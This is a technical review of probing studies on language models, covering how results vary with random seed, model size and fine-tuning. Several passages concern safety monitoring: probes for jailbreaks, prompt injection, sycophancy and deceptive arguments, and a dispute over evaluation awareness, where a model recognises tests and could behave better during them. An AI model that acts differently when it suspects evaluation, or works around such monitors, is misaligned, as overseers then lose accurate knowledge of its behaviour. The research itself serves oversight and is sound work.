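The 25 MultiBERTs runs use the same training recipe, but the random seed changes both the initial weights and the data order from run to run. Five of the runs have intermediate checkpoints, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that.

The runs behave similarly on familiar kinds of test data but less so on unfamiliar ones. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each model several times and measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. On MNLI, agreement was 93.6% when both came from the same pretraining run and 90.1% when they came from different runs. On a set of inference examples designed to make shortcuts fail, agreement was 88.3% within a run and 81.9% across runs. Accuracy on those examples varied by nearly 20 percentage points with the pretraining seed.

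A test of gender bias is closer to probing because it trains a classifier on a frozen model to decide whether a pronoun refers to an occupation word such as "nurse". The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender preferences and real employment statistics. Accuracy was similar for all 25 models, averaging 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

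Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on each model and averaged their bias scores. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the 25 models, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining, and retraining the classifier on a single model would not have shown it.

#### How the Multi-Bootstrap works

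Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to show whether a finding holds for the recipe or only for particular models. It treats both the runs and the test examples as random samples:

1. Make a table with one row per test example and one column per run. Each cell records whether that run's prediction was correct.
2. Draw columns at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
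3. Draw rows in the same way.
4. Average all the cells in the drawn rows and columns.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times.

Each repetition gives one estimate of the recipe's average score:

θ\* = (1 / (nₛ nₓ)) · Σⱼ Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ\*, sⱼ\*)

Here nₛ is the number of runs, nₓ is the number of examples, ℓ is the score in one cell, and the stars mark drawn examples and runs. The spread of the estimates shows how uncertain the average is. If a run has several probes, their scores are averaged first.

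A comparison of two recipes uses the same drawn rows for both. It also uses the same drawn columns if each run of one recipe has a counterpart in the other. The p-value for an improvement is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the opposite sign.

Without step 2, the result applies only to these particular models, and without step 3, only to these particular examples. Sellam and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing two ways of reducing gender bias. One added 50,000 training steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, and the other used such text for all of pretraining. The average bias scores were 0.256 and 0.192, respectively. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they drew only runs, 0.053 when they drew only examples, and 0.132 when they drew both.

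With a single run, step 2 always draws the same column, so even a narrow interval describes only that model. The method's mathematical guarantee also holds only for many runs. With five runs, the bootstrap underestimates the variance between runs by about 20% on average.

### Why probe directions differ between runs

To compare what two probes read, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compute the angles between their subspaces. If Q_A and Q_B are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions of probes A and B, then

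angles = arccos(singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B)

For two probes with a single direction each, this is simply the angle between the two directions.

For MultiBERTs runs with different seeds, the angles between probes at the same step were consistently above 80 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88 degrees apart, so these probes were nearly unrelated. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also did their own early training runs, which started from the same weights as the official runs but used slightly different text. The angle between probes from the two versions was about 60 degrees. The researchers conclude that initial weights affect the directions more than small differences in the data do. The two versions can be compared only early in training, up to step 40,000, so the effect of shared initial weights might be weaker later.

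Scores and layer depths, by contrast, hardly differed between seeds. The similarities between layers were also consistent. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each layer's activations were to every other layer's in models trained with three seeds, and the resulting patterns had an average correlation of 0.996 between seeds.

The directions differ because nothing in training determines which position in the activation vector carries which property. Swapping positions 10 and 200 in every activation vector of a finished model, and rearranging all the weights to match, would not change the model's predictions. A refitted probe would be just as accurate, but two of its weights would have changed places. The random initial weights favour one of many equivalent arrangements, and training builds on it.

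In a simple example, two runs have activations made up of only two numbers. In run A, the first number is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, and in run B, the second number follows this pattern. A probe trained on either run scores 100% on that run, but the angle between the two probes is 90 degrees, and A's probe scores 50% on B if B's first number is unrelated to the label.

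A direction found for a property in one run gives little information about the direction for that property in another. Researchers can use a frozen probe to track a property across the checkpoints of one run, but they have to refit it for a run with a new seed.

The geometry of the activations can still be similar between runs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2021 study of image networks trained from different starting weights. A rotation aligned their later layers as accurately as a general linear map did. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used linear maps to transfer directions between language models from three families. Probes kept most of their performance, but steering directions lost more of their effect in most model pairs. Fitting such a map usually requires activations from both models on the same text.

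### Fifty runs of small Pythia models

*PolyPythias* covers ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes the initial weights and the data order. It also changes what each training sequence contains, because the program shuffles the documents before packing them.

The team used the same kind of codelength probe as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, on seven tasks. F1 and codelength followed similar curves for every seed. The curves were also similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 for F1. This correlation pools all the tasks, so it is high partly because the same tasks are easy at every size.

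Average benchmark accuracy was also stable, but individual answers were less so. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. With four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. The models may all have started with the same wrong default answer, so the early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge.

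*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each model size.

| Steps | Predictions of different runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | all close to uniform, so fairly similar |
| 16 to 256 | more alike, as the models learn word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | less alike, as they begin to use context |
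| after 2,000 | slowly more alike again, but hardly at all in the smallest models |

Prediction error fell throughout training, so runs can improve while becoming less similar. By the end of training, the runs were most similar on frequent words and function words, and less similar on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they were less similar than at initialisation. Probe scores for facts or company names may therefore vary more between runs than scores for grammar. Probing each word class separately across several seeds could test this.

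#### Outlier runs

In two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, training loss spiked and final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size. *PolyPythias* also fitted a statistical model to properties of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. The other runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers returned to earlier ones.

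The outlier runs diverged from the normal training trajectory well before their benchmark scores fell. This isn't yet a practical early warning, because the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

A researcher who had trained only one 410M model would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier. Even without the two outliers, the timing of the 410M runs varied more than that of the 160M runs. The remaining 410M runs left the first state at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, while all the 160M runs left it at about step 2,000. It isn't clear whether larger models vary more in general, since 410M is the largest size in the collection.

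### Order is more stable than timing

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) compared four initialisations of a very small GPT-2 and found that they learned grammatical phenomena in the same order. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained six model sizes with three seeds each. The models always learned easy tasks before hard ones, but the step at which they learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds.

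Sudden changes can have more consistent timing across runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text emerged at similar times across three seeds. The onset of a gradual change is less consistent. A difference of 0.02 in probe accuracy between two runs moves the onset by 2,000 steps if accuracy rises by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, but by only 200 steps if it rises by 0.1.

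Small effects may change sign between pretraining runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial symbol sequences helps a language model. Over three seeds, the effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the average gain on other benchmarks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points.

### Two large models that moved in opposite directions

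For models with billions of parameters, researchers usually have one run per recipe. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, compared seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B with eleven of Apertus 8B, a multilingual decoder. They used multiple-choice questions from five knowledge subjects, such as anatomy, and five reasoning subjects, such as formal logic. At each layer, they measured how far apart the activations for the two groups were:

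R = ‖μ_K − μ_R‖² / (tr Σ_K + tr Σ_R)

Here μ_K and μ_R are the average activations for knowledge and reasoning questions, and each trace is the total variance within one group. They then averaged R over all layers.

| First to last checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 28% to 59% | 26% to 62% |
| Accuracy on reasoning questions | 28% to 46% | 25% to 43% |
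| Separation R in the layer output | 0.275 to 0.156 | 0.252 to 0.323 |
| Linear probe F1 | 0.814 to 0.849 | 0.790 to 0.795 |

Both models got better at answering, but the two groups of questions moved closer together in OLMo and further apart in Apertus. A researcher who had studied only one of the models could have plausibly concluded that training merges knowledge and reasoning, or that it separates them. The probe scores changed much less than R, which is possible because R includes the variance in every direction, while a linear probe can ignore directions that don't help.

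The error bars in the study come from three different sets of questions, so they don't show how much a second run of either model would differ. The OLMo trajectory also includes a middle stage and a stage on long texts, whereas all the Apertus checkpoints come from pretraining. The opposite trends could therefore come from the seed, the data, the architecture or the training stages, and one run of each model isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

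### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a study measures the gap between the onsets of two properties in every run, and the gap is normally distributed across runs. The number of runs then determines how large the average gap has to be to be significant at the 5% level, and how well the study can estimate the spread of the gap.

| Runs | Smallest significant average gap, in measured standard deviations | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
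|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

If the measured standard deviation is 2,000 steps, three runs can establish an average gap of about 5,000 steps or more, and ten runs can establish a gap of about 1,400 or more.

Researchers can also count how often one property comes first. If neither property tends to come first, the probability that five runs all show the predicted order is 1/32, or about 3%. If researchers didn't predict the order in advance, they need six runs that all agree to reach the same probability. Five or six runs are therefore a reasonable minimum for a claim about order, unless the gap is very large.

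Claims about exact timing need about ten runs, because they depend on a good estimate of the spread between runs. Three runs are common but give a very poor estimate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 accuracy points over three fine-tuning runs, and the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

### When only one run exists

Nobody is likely to pretrain a 32-billion-parameter model ten times for a probing study. Researchers with a single run still have several options:

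- They can repeat each probe with several seeds and data splits. The resulting spread is a lower limit on the uncertainty, because it leaves out everything that a new pretraining run would change.
- They can estimate the spread from smaller models. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of how to clean web text for pretraining, measured variation between seeds with five runs of a 400M model because larger runs cost too much. The 410M PolyPythias runs are a reason to treat such estimates as rough.
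- They can repeat only the start of training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' extra MultiBERTs checkpoints up to step 20,000 cover 1% of the full run, which is enough to study early onsets in several seeds.
- They can test the same order in other model families. If Pythia, OLMo and Amber all agree, a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation. If they disagree, the cause could be the seed or any difference between the recipes.
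- They can limit the claim to the model they probed, and give an interval that covers only the test examples.

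## How probe results change with model size

A property is usually easier to read from a larger model than from a smaller one in the same family. How much easier depends on the property, the number of labelled examples, the kind of probe and the layer it reads. The most detailed evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, in which Wu and Wei fitted formulas for probe error to 20 base models, using up to a million labels. Earlier studies compared fewer sizes and rarely varied the number of labels.

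### First comparisons

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, artworks and news headlines through Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes on the last token of each name to predict a location or a date. They scored each probe on held-out names by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains.

| What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
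|---|---|---|---|
| Location, worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location, United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location, New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of a headline | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Scores rose with model size on all six datasets. The gain was smallest for places worldwide, where the 7B model already left little room for improvement. The result was less clear in a harder test, in which Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training labels and measured how well the probe placed that country's cities and landmarks. The error, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.170 at 7B, 0.156 at 13B and 0.164 at 70B, so the largest model had almost no advantage in countries the probe had not trained on.

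*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on one kind of true or false statement and tested them on others. The probes transferred better in the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 than in the 7B version. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Plots of the activations suggest why. At 7B, the comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". At 13B, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", and at 70B the two directions matched.

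They also shifted the activations of false statements along the probe's direction and scored how far the model's answer moved towards "true", from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for a real true statement). With a logistic probe trained on statements about cities, the score rose from 0.13 at 13B to 0.55 at 70B. When they instead used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the direction, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

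Probes seem unable to read some properties in small models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) probed Llama and Qwen models for deceptive arguments. Accuracy was at chance at 1.5B parameters and 70 to 80% above 7B. Binding, which links each entity in a prompt to its attribute, is readable only from about 1B parameters. Too few labels can also produce such a threshold, because a probe may need more labels to beat chance on a small model.

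The Holmes benchmark (Waldis et al., 2024) is the broadest resource for probing linguistic properties. According to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), it probes models of different architectures and sizes, and its morphology scores correlate strongly with reasoning. A shorter version, FlashHolmes, has nearly 200 probing datasets on morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning (*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, 2026). About two thirds of them test syntax or semantics, so a simple average over datasets is a poor measure of how size affects morphology, discourse and reasoning.

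### Datasets with room for a size effect

Wu and Wei first tried public safety datasets and found that most were too easy or too small. The lexical floor ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 AUROC on the 14 datasets where they could measure it. With 32 labels, a probe on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reached at least 0.90 AUROC on seven of the 14. None of the 14 had enough examples to train on more than about 32,000 labels.

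They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which the two examples in each pair have the same text except for the part that decides the label. Each dataset has at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | α | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the answer in a factual statement | 0.22 | 3,427 |
| Sycophancy | whether the claim that the assistant agrees with is true | 0.41 | 1,326 |
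| Policy violation | the policy clause shown with the same content | 0.16 | 2,388 |
| General harm | a few words that make a request harmful or harmless | 0.41 | 112 |
| Jailbreak | the same words, inside a text that pushes the model to comply | 0.21 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | the same words, inside data that an agent reads | 0.19 | 111 |

The constants α and B, explained below, are for Qwen2.5. A truth pair might be "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always the true answer for someone or something else, which stops a probe from learning which answers tend to be false. Test statements also use relations that are missing from the training set, so a probe can't succeed by learning about birthplaces alone. Some word cues remain, since a classifier given only the text reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on given names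 and 0.61 on subclasses, two of the test relations.

Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token at one layer. The CC++ probe, which Cunningham and colleagues developed at Anthropic to monitor conversations, reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the CC++ probe has 100,352.

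The 20 models are seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, and 13 models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 families. Wu and Wei trained each probe on ten dataset sizes, from 32 to a million labels. They used three probe seeds but only one pretraining run per model.

### The size law

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on truth fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line, which means that error follows a power law:

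E(N) = A · N^(−α)

The predicted error is A·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at 1B, and α sets how quickly the error falls with size. For Qwen2.5 on truth, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, and halving the error requires a model about 25 times larger.

The same formula fits the other families, but with very different slopes:

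| Family | Sizes | A | α | Error after doubling the size | Growth needed to halve the error | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 (0.8B to 9B) | 0.133 | 0.405 | × 0.76 | 5.5 times | 404 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 (E2B to 31B) | 0.145 | 0.335 | × 0.79 | 8 times | 1,252 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 (0.5B to 72B) | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 25 times | 3,427 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 (7B and 32B) | 0.152 | 0.174 | × 0.89 | 54 times | 2,848 |
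| Ministral 3 | 3 (3B to 14B) | 0.107 | 0.104 | × 0.93 | about 780 times | 1,449 |

Part of this spread comes from the narrow range of sizes in some families. Wu and Wei refitted the law to every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. With two sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so a study of one pair could have concluded that larger models are harder to probe. With three or more sizes, α was always positive, and it stabilised once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 span a factor of about four, and their α values lie within the range for Qwen2.5 sets of similar span. The α values of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 lie above that range, so those families probably do improve faster with size.

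The type of probe also changes the slope. On Qwen2.5, α is 0.28 for the last-token probe and 0.22 for CC++, because CC++ reads all layers and tokens, which helps small models most. With a million labels, CC++ improved AUROC by 0.08 at 0.5B but by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B.

### The label law

Few researchers have a million labels. With fewer, a probe is further from the error it could eventually reach, and small models are further away than large ones. Wu and Wei built a formula for this in three steps:

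1. With no labels, the error is 0.5, which is chance. With many labels, it approaches the floor E(N).
2. The share of this distance that the probe has yet to cover after D labels is roughly D₀ / (D₀ + D), where D₀ is the number of labels that takes it halfway. Of four one-parameter curves they tried, this one fitted best.
3. D₀ falls as models grow, from 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B. It falls roughly with the square root of size, so they replaced it with B/√N.

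Together these give

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

with B = 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on truth. At 7B, the floor is 0.15 · 7^(−0.22) = 0.098. With 1,000 labels, the share still to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 · √7) = 0.562, and the error is 0.098 + 0.402 · 0.562 = 0.324. At 72B, the floor is 0.059, the share is 0.286 and the error is 0.185. The same calculation for other numbers of labels gives:

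| Labels | Error at 7B | Error at 72B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.185 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.144 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Unlimited | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.039 |

The gap is widest near 1,000 labels, where it is three and a half times as large as with unlimited labels. A researcher using 1,000 labels would measure AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.82 and might conclude that only the 72B model represents truth well, but with enough labels the two models would reach 0.90 and 0.94. The gap is also smaller with 100 labels, because both models are close to chance. The ratio between the two errors is more stable, at 1.75 with 1,000 labels and 1.67 with unlimited labels, so it summarizes the size effect better.

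The formula is approximate, with a root-mean-square deviation of 0.030 and a maximum of 0.115 across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 size and label count. It overestimates the labels needed for the 72B model, which reached an error of 0.15 with 790 labels rather than the predicted 1,500 or so. Replacing B/√N with each model's own D₀ gives errors at 1,000 labels of about 0.37 at 7B and 0.14 at 72B, a wider gap than in the table.

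The square root is also an average over families. Wu and Wei fitted the exponent on N for each family and got 0.51 for Qwen2.5 and 0.64 for Qwen3.5, but only 0.16 for Gemma 4 and 0.11 for Ministral 3. In the last two families, larger models needed only slightly fewer labels to get halfway to their floor.

### Predicting the next larger model

A formula with fitted constants can describe the data well and still predict badly. Wu and Wei therefore fitted the size law to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next larger model. Over 72 predictions at a million labels, the law was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest of the fitted models was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

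Neighbouring sizes have similar errors, so assuming no change is a strong baseline. This baseline came within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the law. The law's advantage is clearer across larger gaps in model size. Given only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, both methods predicted the error at 7B to within 0.02 in 64% of cases. At 72B, the law was within 0.02 in 73% of cases and the baseline in 18%. The 72 predictions share models and tasks, so they provide fewer than 72 independent tests.

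For Qwen2.5-32B on truth, laws fitted to the smaller models predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and the measured crossing was at 9,100. The laws can also be used to choose between adding labels and using a larger model to reach a target error. In 33 of 45 cases, they correctly predicted which option had the smaller product of parameters and labels. The choice would change if human labelling were the main expense.

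Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Its last-token probe had an error of 0.044, which is between the 0.028 that the Qwen3.5 law predicts from the total parameter count and the 0.089 it predicts from the active count.

### Size compared with training time

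Probe error also falls as a model trains. Wu and Wei ran the last-token probe on truth at several OLMo 3 checkpoints, with a million labels:

| Point in pretraining | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (step 10,000 for 7B, step 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not measured |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

After about 2% of stage 1, the 32B model was already close to where the 7B model finished the stage.

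For OLMo 3, doubling the model size lowered the error about as much as quadrupling the training steps. Between the first two rows, the 7B model's steps grew 141-fold and its error fell by 47%, or about 9% for each doubling of steps. The 32B model's error also fell by about 9% per doubling. At the end of stage 1, the 32B model's error was lower than the 7B model's by about 16% for each doubling of size. These are rough averages from two models, and extra steps may have helped more early in the stage than late.

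Stage 2 doesn't follow the same trend. It added only 3% as many steps to the 7B model, but the probe error fell by 30%. More training of the same kind would have lowered the error by less than 1%, so the change in training text is a more likely cause. A law that predicts probe error from model size and training length would therefore also need a term for the training text. The rise from 0.105 to 0.111 in the released model is small enough that a different probe seed or layer could produce it.

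### The dispute over evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, which would let researchers forecast it for future models.

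In one study of 15 instruction-tuned models, from 0.27B to 70B parameters, researchers took the difference at each layer between the average activations for test-like and deployment-like prompts from a set of 203 examples. They then used this direction to classify 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The best layer's AUROC was further from 0.5 in larger models.

The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper gives no exponent and does not test the power law's predictions on a held-out model. It also leaves out Qwen2.5, whose scores did not rise with size, on the grounds that these models had probably seen benchmark data in training. GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

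Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test on more sizes per family and included Qwen2.5:

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
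| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |

Scores went up and down with size in Qwen2.5 and fell steadily in Gemma 2. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen2.5. The fall in Gemma 2 may partly be noise. With 400 prompts, a useless direction has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03, and choosing the best of 46 layers with either sign could raise the AUROC to about 0.57, barely below Gemma 2 27B's score of 0.586.

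The move from late to early layers may only show that the probe is picking up on the wording of the prompts. This is a simpler explanation than Manek's interpretation that large models recognise tests sooner. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 is the first layer, and Manek reads the activations before that layer's attention step. Each vector should then depend only on its own token, so the probe is adding up scores for individual words. Its AUROC of 0.754 suggests that many prompts can be classified by their wording alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* raises a similar concern about layout.

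In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2026 study found evidence that probes respond more to the usual layout of benchmark questions than to whether a prompt is really a test.

### What a lower error means

A larger model could have a lower probe error because it has learned more information, it represents the property more clearly, its vectors are longer, or its developers trained it on better text. The evidence only partly separates these explanations.

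A truth probe can't recognise a false statement about an obscure ship if the model never learned who operated it. Wu and Wei tried to control for differences in knowledge in the sycophancy dataset by keeping only facts that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct judged correctly in both the true and the false version. Probe error still fell with model size, twice as steeply as it did for truth. But only 12% of the pairs passed this filter, and random yes-or-no answers would pass 25%. Many of the remaining facts may therefore be lucky guesses, and knowledge could still explain part of the decline.

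Small models don't seem to encode the same information in a non-linear form. In 13 base models, probes with a hidden layer of 256 units changed AUROC by −0.001 on average compared with linear probes, and Gurnee and Tegmark also found little improvement from non-linear probes at any size. The choice of layer mattered more in the smaller of two models compared at 100,000 labels. Switching from the last layer to the best one lowered the error by 0.084 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 0.018 in the 72B model, so comparing only their last layers would widen the gap between them by 0.066. The best layer was 64 to 80% of the way through the network at every size, so a fixed relative depth in that range is a safer choice than the last layer for this task.

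Vector length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Longer vectors give the probe more capacity, which should raise the number of labels it needs, but that number fell as models grew. Longer vectors may still help by offering more combinations to read from, as they do in random networks. In Wu and Wei's data, vector length predicts the number of labels almost as well as parameter count does, because the two grow together. None of the 59 models they probed is untrained, so their data can't show how much of the size effect exists before training. Training does matter at a fixed vector length, since the OLMo 3 7B model's error fell from 0.286 to 0.105 across its checkpoints.

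Training text and methods probably explain much of the difference between families. At 7B parameters, the fitted laws give an error on truth of 0.06 for Qwen3.5 and 0.11 for OLMo 3, a larger ratio than between the errors of the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another therefore reveals little about the effect of size. Pythia models are easier to compare because they share their training text. Gurnee and Tegmark found that larger Pythia models also represented places and dates more accurately, so better text can't fully explain why larger models do better. Applying the six safety datasets to Pythia, with an untrained copy of each size as a baseline, would separate the effect of size from those of training text and vector length.

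## What task fine-tuning does to linguistic information in encoders

Most users of an encoder fine-tune it on a labelled task, such as sentiment classification, which changes all its weights. From about 2019, several groups tested whether the linguistic information that BERT acquires in pretraining survives this step. They mostly used the same procedure:

1. Add a small output layer to the pretrained encoder and train both on the task, typically for one to five passes over its data.
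2. Remove the output layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Train new probes on each layer for properties such as part of speech or word order.
4. Compare their scores with those of the same kind of probe on the untuned encoder.

### Small losses in BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on inference between sentences (MNLI), question answering (SQuAD) and dependency parsing, which finds the word that each word depends on. Their main probes were small neural networks that label words and the links between them. The table gives the F1 before fine-tuning and the change in points afterward.

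| Property | Untuned BERT | Random weights | Tuned on MNLI | Tuned on SQuAD | Tuned on parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Named entities | 96.2 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
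| Relations between entities | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered probing scores by at most 3 points, far less than replacing the weights with random ones did. Two fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint can differ by about 0.7 points, so many of the smaller changes may be noise. The clearest drops were on constituents in the MNLI model, on parts of speech, dependencies and semantic roles in the SQuAD model, and on relations in the parsing model. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is conservative.

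Fine-tuning mostly changed BERT's upper layers. Activations before and after tuning differed little below the last layers for MNLI, but diverged after layer 7 for SQuAD and from layer 4 or 5 for parsing. When the lower layers were frozen during tuning, MNLI accuracy held up until the last two layers were frozen as well, and SQuAD scores dropped when three or fewer layers could change. Parsing needed more trainable layers than either, although probes can already read much of a sentence's syntax from untuned BERT.

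BERT's activations also changed much more on MNLI and SQuAD text than on Wikipedia sentences. The probing datasets come from other corpora, so the small losses in the table may understate how much the activations change on the task's own text.

### How the result depends on pooling

A probe for a property of a whole sentence needs one vector per sentence. This can be the average of all the token vectors or the vector of the first token, a marker that doesn't represent a word and whose vector classifiers usually use. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tried both on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They trained linear probes to detect two swapped neighbouring words, a noun or verb that doesn't fit the sentence, and two clauses in the wrong order.

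The table shows how fine-tuning changed the swapped-word probe's accuracy, in points averaged over layers 7 to 12. Models tuned on CoLA classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, and those tuned on SST-2 classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average of tokens | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
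| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Most of the word-order knowledge that models appear to gain from tuning on CoLA disappears when the probe uses the average of the token vectors instead of the first token's vector. The untuned model's averaged vectors were also about as good as the tuned model's first-token vectors. Mosbach and colleagues therefore suspected that tuning had mainly taught the model to collect in the first token information that other tokens already held. In support of this, they found that after tuning on CoLA, RoBERTa's first token attended to many more words in the last three layers. When they tuned RoBERTa with averaged vectors instead, its attention changed much less.

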